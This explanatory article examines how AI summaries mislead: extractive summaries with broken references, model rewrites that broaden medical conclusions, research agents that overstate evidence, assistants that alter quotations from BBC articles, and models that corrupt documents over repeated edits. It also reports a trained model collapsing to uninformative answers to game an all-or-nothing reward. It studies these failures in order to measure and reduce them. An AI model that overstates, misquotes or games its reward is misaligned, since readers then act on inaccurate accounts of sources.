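*'Keep it Together'* (2024), a paper on a system that extracts sentences from technical documents, treats copied text as free of hallucinations, as Vectara has done. It says extractive summaries present the source's information "verbatim and hence, without any hallucination".

Zhang and colleagues tested whether summaries made of copied text can mislead by running 16 extractive systems on 100 news articles. Four annotators, two of them from the research team, labelled the 1,600 summaries and found at least one problem in 484 of them (30.3%).

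### Five faults in copied summaries

One of the articles is about trash on Mount Everest. Most climbers fail to reach the summit, but they leave thousands of pounds of trash behind, so a team from the Indian army plans to collect some of it. Further down, the article mentions that more than 200 people have died trying to climb the mountain, and that other groups have tried to clean it up before.

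One of the 16 systems extracts parts of sentences. It took "More than 200 climbers have died" from the sentence about deaths and left out what the climbers were attempting. It then added "to clean up the trash" from the sentence about earlier clean-ups. Anyone who reads only the summary will think that more than 200 people died collecting rubbish, although every word comes from the article.

Zhang and colleagues call this incorrect discourse. It is the rarest of their five types of fault:

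| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "he" or "that" refers to something different in the summary than in the source | A summary goes straight from climbers failing to reach the summit to "That's why" the army team is going | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | The word has no clear referent in the summary | After a sentence about a regulator fining an energy company, a summary cites "its website", which could belong to either | 247 (15.4%) |
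| Incorrect discourse | A linking word or a fragment attaches to the wrong neighbour and implies a false connection | Climbers die while clearing rubbish | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete discourse | A linking word or a fragment lacks the context it needs | A summary opens with "But they do leave their trash" | 171 (10.7%) |
| Other misleading information | The choice of sentences gives a wrong impression in some other way | A summary of an eating contest leaves out the winner | 79 (4.9%) |

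The summary of the eating contest describes teams of football players and wrestlers trying to eat as much steak as they could. It then copies a sentence saying that the contest "wasn't even close" and another about "more than 13 pounds of steak". The winner was a 124-pound woman competing alone, but the summary leaves her out, so a reader will probably assume that the athletes won.

Two annotators labelled each summary and resolved their disagreements about pronouns and links. They didn't have to agree on whether a summary was misleading in some other way, which is a more subjective judgement. Zhang and colleagues counted only the 79 summaries that both annotators marked this way. Including those marked by only one annotator would have raised the count to 149, or 9.3% of summaries.

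### How many of the summaries are false?

Only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse make a summary imply something that the source does not entail. At most 63 + 18 = 81 summaries (5.1% of all summaries) have either error, since some may have both. The other flagged summaries, at least 403 of 484 (83%), have only missing context or a misleading selection, which Zhang and colleagues accept are less severe.

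In tests of older systems, copied summaries failed entailment much less often than rewritten ones. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about 30% of abstractive summaries from the same news collection were not entailed by their articles. The matching figure for copied summaries is at most 5.1%, about a sixth as high. The headline figure of 30.3% for copying should not be compared with the 30% for rewriting, because it also counts problems other than failures of entailment.

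The 5.1% does not include every false statement. One summary about newborn quintuplets contains the fragment "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets". The full sentence in the article attributes this claim to early news reports and limits it to the United States. The article then corrects even that, because a couple in San Antonio had quintuplet girls in 1959. The fragment is false, but the study lists it as an example of incomplete discourse. Misleading selections can also do as much harm as false statements. Including all 79 of them would raise the total to at most 160 summaries, or 10%.

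### Why the first three sentences did best

The number of faults varied greatly between systems. The table lists six of the 16, with the average number of fault types per summary. ROUGE-2 is the version of ROUGE that counts shared two-word sequences.

| System | ROUGE-2 | Fault types per summary |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 13.03 | 0.05 |
| MatchSumm | 15.42 | 0.22 |
| Histruct+ (the newest system) | 14.43 | 0.30 |
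| TextRank | 11.06 | 0.46 |
| Oracle, whole sentences | 25.09 | 0.63 |
| Oracle, parts of sentences | 33.38 | 1.04 |

The best system copies only the first three sentences of the source. Because these are consecutive, the sentence that a "he" or a "but" depends on is usually copied too. Faults arise mainly when the third sentence is incomplete without the fourth.

The two oracles pick the source text that most closely matches the human summary, to show how high an extractive system could score on ROUGE. They aren't usable products, because they need a human summary to work from. They often take sentences from the middle of an article, where pronouns and linking words depend on what came before. The oracle that extracts parts of sentences can also join pieces that don't belong together, and it produced the Everest deaths example. The two oracles account for 167 of the 578 fault labels in the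 study. Without them, the average falls from 0.36 fault types per summary to 0.29, so the overall average somewhat overstates how often a usable system would go wrong.

Distance between the copied sentences is a more likely cause of these faults than a high ROUGE score, since each gap can separate a word from its context. Among the other 14 systems, the three with the lowest ROUGE scores had the most faults.

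Copying the opening is a good way to avoid these faults, but it summarises many documents poorly. The first three sentences of the Everest article cover the failed climbs and the rubbish but stop just before the army expedition, which is the article's main news. The study did not count such omissions, nor the cutting step that extract-then-write left out of the vegetable article. News articles also put their main points first, which other documents may not do. Zhang and colleagues found nine coreference or discourse problems in 23 oracle summaries of biomedical papers.

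### Detecting the faults

Most older faithfulness scores could barely detect these problems. Zhang and colleagues compared five scores with the number of fault types that people found in each summary. BERTScore had the highest correlation, at 0.37, and none of the others exceeded 0.17. DAE, which checks grammatical links between words within a sentence, gave an average error of 0.00 to the oracle that extracts parts of sentences, although that oracle was the worst of the 16 systems. FactCC's developers trained it with unaltered source sentences as examples of faithful text, so it learned to classify copied text as faithful.

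EXTEVAL, Zhang and colleagues' own score, adds up the results of four checks:

- For incorrect coreference, a program groups all the words that refer to the same thing, once in the source and once in the summary. EXTEVAL flags a word if its group changes. In the harbour example, "He" belongs with Martin Reed in the source and with Tom Hale in the summary.
- For incomplete coreference, it flags a pronoun or a phrase like "the man" that comes first in its group in the summary but not in the source.
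- For discourse faults, it looks for linking words such as "but" and "however" whose neighbouring sentence is missing, and for fragments cut off from the part of the sentence before them.
- For other misleading information, it measures how far the emotional tone of the summary differs from that of the source.

EXTEVAL's correlation with the human labels was 0.54. It raises few false alarms but misses many errors. Of the 32 incorrect coreferences it flagged, 28 were real, but these were fewer than half of those people had found. The tone check hardly helped detect misleading selections (correlation 0.14), and none of the other three checks would catch the missing winner of the eating contest.

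The 0.54 may also overstate EXTEVAL's performance, because its lists of pronouns and linking words contain only terms that were frequent in these same summaries. On a separate set of summaries by four extractive systems, its correlation with expert ratings of consistency was only 0.10. Later evaluators have turned to LLM judges, and the instructions for the judge in *FineSurE* (2024) list wrong pronoun references and wrong links between statements among the errors to look for.

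### Do current language models make the same mistakes?

All 16 systems are from 2022 or earlier. A current language model might avoid copying a sentence that contains "he" without the name it refers to. But there seems to be no published count of the five faults in summaries extracted by a recent model, and the closest tests measure other things.

The closest human evaluation is by Parmar, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Enhancing Coherence in Extractive Summarization*. They numbered the sentences of 1,000 texts, including news, debates and meetings, and asked Falcon-40B to select the best ones. Annotators gave its summaries an average of 3.46 out of 5 for coherence and 4.09 for consistency, defined as containing only statements that the source entails. Exact copies should score close to 5 for consistency if people judge each sentence alone. Either Falcon altered some of the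 sentences or the annotators noticed false implications like the one about Hale's offer, but we can't tell which from the ratings.

A language model asked to copy sentences may alter them. *LaMSUM* (2024) reports that a model asked for an extractive summary of 50 sentences wrote an abstractive one, even though it could explain the difference between the two.

More recent tests mostly measure how well models choose text. In *OrderSum* (2025), the sentences GPT-4o selected from news articles had a slightly lower ROUGE score than the articles' first three sentences. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) compares the passages that models extract from research papers with those that people chose. A model could do well on either test and still put a sentence containing "that's why" after one that doesn't give the reason.

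Readers may also accept less coherence in exchange for better content. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026), a program combined sentences it picked from several model-written summaries. People preferred the combined version in 61 of 100 comparisons and the ordinary summary in 26, although they rated the combined versions slightly lower for coherence.

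### Quotations that stop too soon

The fragment about the Busby girls went wrong because of where the system cut the sentence. Suppose an inspector's report on the Harwick pier contains one of these sentences:

> No test has shown that the pier is safe.

> It is possible that the pier is safe.

> The pier is safe if fewer than 20 people stand on it.

"The pier is safe" is an exact quotation from any of the three, but it misrepresents them all because it leaves out a negation, a hedge or a condition. The software in *RecaLLM* would not prevent this, because it lets a quotation end at any word.

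Human editors can also mislead with copied words. In *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, Song, Song and colleagues (2023) study headlines that change a speaker's meaning by quoting them out of context. They point out that readers take quotation marks as a sign of reliability. A clipped quotation may therefore be more persuasive than a paraphrase with the same mistake.

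It is hard to say how often language models mislead by leaving out a source's qualifiers or context. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 761,495 citations by ten search-connected models with the pages they cited. Its scoring has separate levels for claims that lost a crucial qualifier, reversed the source's meaning or took on a misleading context. It found that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented their source, but few of these were partial distortions, and in most the page did not support the claim at all. This suggests that lost qualifiers are a smaller problem than invention, at least when models may use their own words. However, the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model that might overlook a missing word such as "if".

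Quoting whole sentences prevents these cuts, but may still leave out an exception in the next sentence. A medicine leaflet might read, "Take two tablets every four hours. People with kidney disease should take only one." The first sentence makes sense by itself and has no pronoun or linking word for EXTEVAL to flag, but a summary that copied only that sentence would be dangerous for a patient with kidney disease.

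### Accurate copies of bad sources

A quotation can be complete, in context and still wrong, because the source is false or out of date. It can also be true but about something else. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, separate these last two problems from plain falsehood with 959 multiple-choice questions. One kind of question asks for a state's minimum wage on a particular date. Each question comes with three passages:

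- a correct passage, such as California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015;
- a true passage about something slightly different, such as the wage a year later;
- a false passage, which gives the later wage as the answer for 2015.

The last two passages support the same wrong answer. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered the questions first with no passage and then with different combinations of passages. The table shows how often a model switched to the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without a passage.

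| Passages supplied | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| True but about something else | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but about something else, plus the correct passage | 0.9% |
| False, plus the correct passage | 21.0% |

When the correct passage was present, the false one did far more damage if it came first (38.1%) than if it came second (3.9%).

The models answered with a single letter, so this did not test copying. But a system that quoted the 2016 wage word for word would be completely faithful to its passage and still give the user the wrong wage. FaithEval would even give a model credit for following its false passages in this way. Telling the models to use only passages that apply to the question, and otherwise to decline to answer, roughly halved the errors from true but irrelevant passages, mostly because the models declined more often. It also lowered their accuracy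 even when they had the correct passage.

Medical sources often disagree because knowledge changes. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) had five models answer six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, using research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. They treated the official Australian leaflets as correct and compared the models' answers with them. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate and less consistent, so a search step needs to do more than fetch the passages that best match the question.

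A retracted paper is harder to spot, because the text itself may not mention the retraction. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Mike Thelwall, who ran a separate test, told Retraction Watch that ChatGPT had "reported some retracted facts as true" (*AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*). Newer models that search the web may do better.

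Copying is no worse than paraphrasing in this respect, since a faithful paraphrase of a retracted finding is just as wrong. But making a system more faithful may not make it more reliable. In the test by Seo and colleagues, a Claude Haiku model misrepresented its sources least often, in 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable kinds of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations, but only 8.0% of its citations were to unsuitable kinds of source. Models that shared a search system cited similar kinds of source, so the search step probably affects the suitability of sources more than how the model writes.

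### Making a sentence stand alone

Missing context has a partial remedy called *decontextualisation*, which means editing a sentence just enough for it to make sense by itself. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, define it precisely. Let s be a sentence, c the sentences before it, and s′ the edited version. Then s′ must be understandable with no context, and:

meaning of s′ with no context = meaning of s in context c

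An editor first decides whether this is possible. A sentence from the middle of a story may depend so heavily on what came before that no small edit will do. If it is possible, the editor can:

1. replace pronouns and partial names with full names;
2. delete linking words that no longer link to anything, such as "therefore";
3. add a short phrase that the context supplied, such as a place or an event;
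4. add optional background, such as who a person is.

One of their examples begins "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final". The edited version replaces "Their" with "The Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup" after "thus far". Of the 11,290 Wikipedia sentences in their training data, 60% needed edits like these, 31% already stood alone, and 9% could not be fixed. News was substantially harder in a pilot study, so results would probably be worse for articles like the one about Everest.

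The method would fix the copied sentence "He has offered to pay half the cost" by changing "He" to "Martin Reed". The Everest sentence that begins "That's why" is harder to fix. Deleting those words is safe but loses the reason for the expedition, and keeping the reason means writing a new clause about the rubbish. The leaflet would remain dangerous, because the definition counts only earlier sentences as context and the warning comes later. The definition also excludes what a sentence suggests but doesn't state. The sentence saying that Croatia's best result is a lost final implies that the team has never won, but an edited version doesn't have to preserve that implication.

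Every such edit rewrites a little of the source and can introduce an error that copying would have avoided. If the editor picks the wrong name, a vague "He" becomes a definite false claim that Tom Hale offered to pay. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple program to replace wrong references with the right name, and it corrected only 16 of 28. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) describes an AI editor that changes a single word, turning "roughly 1.5 percent" into "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49%, that edit makes an accurate statement false.

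Language models are better at adding context than the older programs, but their accuracy depends on the method. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) compared four methods that use GPT-4o to split an answer into claims that each stand alone. The original text entailed 99.2% of the claims from the best method and 89.1% from the worst. Some of those errors may come from splitting the sentences rather than adding context.

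Claimify scored 99.0% in its developers' own evaluation. It rejects a sentence if readers would probably disagree about what it means, which risks omitting information. The system in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) instead leaves a sentence unchanged if it can't fix it, so readers may misunderstand it.

Deciding how much context to add is hard even for a careful editor. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric cars in which John Smith supports government regulation. The sentence "John Smith supports government regulations" includes his full name and seems complete, but it leaves out that he was discussing electric cars, and he may oppose regulation in healthcare.

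Claimify also puts words it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Readers then need to check only a few words against the source instead of a whole paraphrase. But brackets mark only additions, so a deleted "therefore" or "if" would need its own mark.

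## What does rewriting get wrong in current models, and can training reduce it?

A model that writes in its own words can avoid many of the faults of copied summaries, for example by replacing an unclear "he" with a name or including an exception from the next sentence. But it can also change what the source claims, often only slightly. If a drug did better than a placebo in one trial, the model may write that the drug "is effective", which sounds like the same finding but covers far more patients.

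### Conclusions that become too broad

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, plus 100 full medical articles. Two experts coded the conclusions of every source and summary as either restricted or generalised. A third person, who didn't know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them and mostly agreed. A conclusion counts as generalised if it does any of the following:

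- It describes a whole category without saying how many members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective". Linguists call this a *generic*.
- It reports a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied.
- It recommends an action.

One of the abstracts reports a trial in which two particular weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and adds the claim that the drug is safe. Copying the original sentence would have prevented both the omissions and the added claim.

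The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, had a generalised conclusion. The second prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
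| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Peters and Chin-Yee say that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to generalise, but this is a ratio of odds. The summaries generalised about four and a half times as often as the abstracts (89% against 20%). For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts', which again does not mean that they generalised five times as often. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

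Not every case the researchers counted would mislead a reader. One abstract says that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers, and DeepSeek's summary says that it "is associated" with fewer, as many doctors would. The abstracts' own conclusions were also generalised in a fifth of cases, and a system that copied them would repeat those generalisations. But when the models changed the scope of a conclusion, they usually broadened it. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 100 medical conclusions and narrowed three.

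The accuracy prompt made generalised conclusions more likely in every model that got it except Claude. Across all the models, it roughly doubled the odds of one. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%.

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training is partly to blame, because people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another explanation. It found that two leading models interpret generics differently from scientists, and suggests that models may give them a wider meaning than the writer intended. That could explain why a summary exaggerates a generic in the source, but not the most common change Peters and Chin-Yee found, in which the model replaces a quantity in the source with a generic.

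### Overstatement in research reports

Newer models still overstate their sources, at least when they write long reports from many documents. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls this *smoothing*, which means drawing a conclusion that some of the evidence supports but that is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. In one example, a report says that a method for training models on private data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the participants' data, but the cited papers say only that the method reduces it.

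To measure smoothing, a program extracts the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one language model collects supporting passages from the cited documents, and another looks for passages that limit or contradict it. An LLM judge compares the conclusion with both sets and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On their largest set of questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research.

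These rates are probably too high. Two people scored 73 of the conclusions, and the first agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. If the same share held for Claude Opus 5.5, its rate would fall from 52% to about 32%, not counting any cases the judge missed.

Some of the smoothing also comes from not reading the sources. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which for Luna were typically snippets of under 600 characters. A conclusion could match the snippet but conflict with a caveat further down the page. Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving both models the full documents, instructions to calibrate their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

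| What the model received | GPT Luna 5.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29.4 | 60.9 |
| Web search and instructions | 25.7 | 44.2 |
| Full documents | 23.4 | 50.7 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12.1 | 25.1 |

Each change helped a little, and together they removed more than half of the smoothing. The reports also became longer, so the models did not improve by saying less. One report, on how AI systems can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks, had ruled out permanently freezing parts of the system, although some of its sources supported doing so. With the documents and the instructions, the model listed freezing as one of several options. It was still writing in its own words, so rewriting does not have to cause overstatement.

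### Answers about the news

The largest field studies with human judges concern news. In the first, in February 2025, the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them about current events. According to Nieman Lab, BBC journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers, and 19% introduced factual errors such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations that the assistants attributed to BBC articles, which readers would assume to be copied, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

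The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the study on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the same four assistants in 14 languages and found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers (*Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*). Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information.

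Only some of this is evidence about rewriting. Sourcing problems include attributing a claim to the wrong outlet, and an outdated answer may accurately report an old article. Gemini's overall rate of 76% came mainly from poor sourcing. The 20% figure is the closest to an error rate for rewriting, but even that is too broad. The broadcasters were also judging products that compete with them for readers, though this doesn't affect whether a date is wrong.

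The assistants may be improving. ASIS, an association for security professionals, compares the BBC's original 51% with 37% in the later study. The later study's overall rate was 45%, so the 37% presumably covers only the questions about BBC news. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### When a rewrite becomes the next source

All these studies examine text that a model has written once. But people also ask models to revise their own drafts, and one model's summary may become another's source. Small changes can add up. Suppose a first rewrite of the ferry notice says the operator "expects to resume service within two weeks, subject to approval". A second shortens this to "expects to resume service within two weeks", and a third says service "will resume within two weeks". Each version is close to the one before, but the condition has disappeared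 and an expectation has become a promise. The third model could not have restored the condition because its source didn't contain it.

A simple calculation shows how fast this can happen. If each pass keeps a fact with probability p, the probability that the fact survives n passes is pⁿ. For p = 0.98 and ten passes:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

A document with 50 such facts would have about 41 left, on average. After 100 passes, it would have between six and seven. This assumes that a fact that has survived so far always has a 98% chance of surviving the next pass, and that no later pass restores a lost fact.

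Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. An LLM judge checked how many of the original facts remained. One text was a report that a lorry driver had been fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. Llama-3.1-8B translated it into Thai and back. In the version after ten rounds, a bus received a $50,000 fine because of a falling rock. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion.

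Llama's factual accuracy on news articles declined over four times as fast when it translated them through Thai as when it translated them through French. Accuracy also fell when the models rephrased English text 100 times, despite instructions to preserve its full meaning, so translation isn't the only cause.

With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in the French chain dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off, probably because the model had reached wording that it translated back almost unchanged. A fact that survives the first few passes of such a chain is therefore likely to survive the rest. Stricter instructions not to add, omit or change details also preserved more facts. All the models had between seven and nine billion parameters, and larger ones may lose facts more slowly.

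### Long editing jobs

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested larger models on realistic editing. They collected documents from 52 fields, such as accounts, recipes and sheet music, and wrote pairs of instructions in which the second reverses the first. For example, a model splits a ledger into files by type of expense, then merges them into one file in date order. A perfect editor would end up with the original ledger. After each round trip, a program written for that type of document compares the result with the original, ignoring harmless changes such as writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g.

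Each of the 19 models made 20 edits in a row, or ten round trips. The first two columns of figures show the average percentage of the document still intact. The last column shows what would have remained if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
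| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 0.04 |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average, less than the constant-rate calculation predicts. One likely reason is that some documents are much harder to edit than others. Suppose half of the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 10% of their content on each round trip. After one round trip, the average document keeps 95% of its content. A constant 5% loss per round trip would leave 60% after ten, but the actual average would be 67%, because half of the documents would still be intact.

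The damage was uneven. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of it to round trips that lowered a document's score by at least ten points at once. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had included at least one such drop. The pⁿ formula may therefore give a reasonable average but be a poor guide to any single document. A user is more likely to find nothing wrong for several edits and then lose a whole section than to find one fact in fifty missing after each edit.

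The stronger models' errors are also harder to notice. The best models' errors were mostly changes to content they kept, whereas weaker models mostly deleted content. A rewritten recipe, for instance, might still list the butter but in the wrong amount.

Copying the parts of a document that don't need to change should prevent much of this. Laban and colleagues gave four of the models tools for reading and writing files and running code, so the models could have changed one passage and left the rest alone. All four did slightly worse with the tools, and GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. But the models often wrote out whole files, and the set-up was basic, so this is not a good test of careful partial editing.

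These figures don't apply directly to summaries or light rewording, because the tasks required major restructuring of documents. Results were also much better for shorter documents. GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% of those ten times as long. Models are also improving quickly. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are only 16 months apart, and newer models are now available.

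### Training on marked errors

Developers can also try to train models to rewrite more faithfully. The two methods below let the model use its own words, whereas CopyPasteLLM is trained to prefer copied answers.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* that most of an unfaithful summary is usually supported by the source. They had four small models write about 112,000 summaries of news articles and chats, then had GPT-4o mark the unsupported words. GPT-4o marked only 8% of the tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's unfaithful summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Training a model to avoid the whole summary would therefore mostly penalize correct text.

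They compared three ways of using the marks, each combined with ordinary training on the faithful summaries:

- *Gradient ascent* reverses the usual training step for the marked tokens, so that they become less likely.
- *Unlikelihood training* rewards the model for giving a high probability to anything other than the marked token.
- *Task vector negation* trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

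The first two sound alike but behave differently once a token has become rare. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a marked token. Training tries to make these quantities as small as possible:

gradient ascent: log p

unlikelihood: −log(1 − p)

When p, the model's probability for a token in a marked error, falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the unlikelihood loss falls from 0.69 to 0.01. This loss can't go below zero, so lowering p further gains almost nothing, and training mostly affects other tokens. Gradient ascent minimizes log p, which falls from −0.69 to −4.6 over the same range and has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering p. This probably explains why gradient ascent worked only when the marked errors had a tiny weight in training, and could otherwise leave the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped when the errors had more weight than the faithful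 summaries.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. G-Eval here is GPT-4o's rating of faithfulness, with a maximum of 5.

| Training | G-Eval, chats | AlignScore, chats | G-Eval, CNN and Daily Mail | G-Eval, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.581 | 0.900 | 4.733 | 4.585 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.641 | 0.918 | 4.737 | 4.632 |
| Unlikelihood | 4.749 | 0.918 | 4.796 | 4.702 |
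| Task vector negation | 4.760 | 0.928 | 4.785 | 4.686 |

Huang and colleagues call unlikelihood training the most effective method overall. Task vector negation did slightly better on chats with this model, but it lowered the G-Eval score of the smallest model, which has one billion parameters. The gains are modest, and nobody checked them by hand. GPT-4o both marked the errors and rated the results, so part of the gain may come from the models learning to write text that GPT-4o rates highly.

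It is also unclear how the summaries improved, because Huang and colleagues did not measure copying, length or omissions. Their main example suggests a mixture of causes. In a chat, Pam has to shop, cook and clean, so she asks Robert to collect some balloons, and he tells her to text him the shop's address. The model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would help "by providing the address". After unlikelihood training, it wrote that he had "requested the store's address", which correctly rewords the chat. But the new summary left out the shopping, cooking and cleaning, which the old one had reported correctly.

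### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained to write answers that score higher. To score each answer, a program fetches relevant web pages and a second model checks whether they contradict it. The answer scores 1 if the second model finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any, which the paper calls a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. A separate penalty discourages the model being trained from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

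The all-or-nothing score favours short answers, because every extra claim is another chance to lose the point. When the penalty for drifting was too weak, the model started giving very brief, uninformative answers.

Training with a suitable penalty reduced the share of false claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%. Rewarding the percentage of supported claims reduced it to 40.6%, but made the answers noticeably worse on a general test of quality. Rewarding answers that an LLM judge considered good raised it to 65.4%. This increase fits Peters and Chin-Yee's suspicion that training for general appeal can make models less careful.

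In this case, it is clear where the gains came from. Before training, the model's short biographies contained an average of 30.0 claims, 8.8 of them correct. Afterwards they contained 13.6, with 8.6 correct. The model had mainly stopped making claims that it was likely to get wrong. The same thing happened on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, where the model could say that it didn't know. These figures, per 100 questions, follow from the published rates:

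| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| After training | 18 | 27 | 55 |

When the model had to answer every question, its accuracy hardly changed, at 20.2% before training and 20.6% after. Training improved its ability to identify questions it couldn't answer correctly, without adding to its knowledge. This helps people who would otherwise act on a wrong answer.

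However, the model in these tests answered from memory rather than from a source, so the results don't show that the method makes summaries more faithful. The reward penalises only contradictions, so it would miss the unsupported claim that a storm damaged the pier, which the ferry notice doesn't contradict. A reward for summaries would have to require support for every claim. It would also have to give credit for including the facts readers need, or the model could earn the full reward by reporting only that the ferry had stopped.

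## How do systems that answer only in quotations work, and what do readers lose?

Developers can stop a model from writing the answer, rather than train it to rewrite more faithfully. VerbatimRAG, an open-source system from KR Labs, uses a model to find the relevant text and sometimes to draft a template for presenting it. Ordinary software then copies the text into the answer.

### How VerbatimRAG builds an answer

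The steps below follow the package page, KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, and the technical guide, KR Labs' *Verbatim Core (Extractor)*.

1. Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into passages and indexes them for search.
2. When a question arrives, the search step fetches the passages that match it best.
3. An extractor marks the spans in each passage that answer the question. It can be a language model told to return exact text, or a small classifier that labels pieces of the passage as relevant or irrelevant.
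4. If a language model did the extracting, the software checks that every span it returned exists in the original text. A classifier only marks positions in the text, so it can't misquote.
5. The software inserts the spans, unchanged, into the slots of a template and adds citations.

Suppose a passenger asks how to travel while the Harwick ferry is out of service. The search finds the notice, the extractor marks the sentence "The council is running a replacement bus, which does not carry bicycles", and the software places it under a heading such as "Findings".

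The system guarantees that every quoted span exists in one of the retrieved documents. On this basis, KR Labs advertises a system that "prevents hallucination". But a span can exist in the source and still be irrelevant, incomplete or out of context. For example, the operator's promise quoted without its condition would pass the check in step 4, and so would the sentence about 400 weekday passengers, which doesn't answer the question.

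The guarantee also doesn't cover the template. KR Labs offers fixed templates, which need no language model, and templates that a model writes for each question. A generated template can imply a false connection, as the transitions in Long and colleagues' CP-Link prompt probably did.

*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025), which describes an early version of the system, includes an example of a template that misrepresents a quotation. The question is about a patient's emergency operation, and the model's template begins "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:". Three sentences from the patient's record follow. The first mentions the reason for the operation, a ruptured aneurysm. The second describes the operation, and the third reports that the wound is healing well. Every sentence is copied exactly, but the template presents the healing wound as a reason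 for the surgery. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce framing errors, and recommend checking them for factual accuracy.

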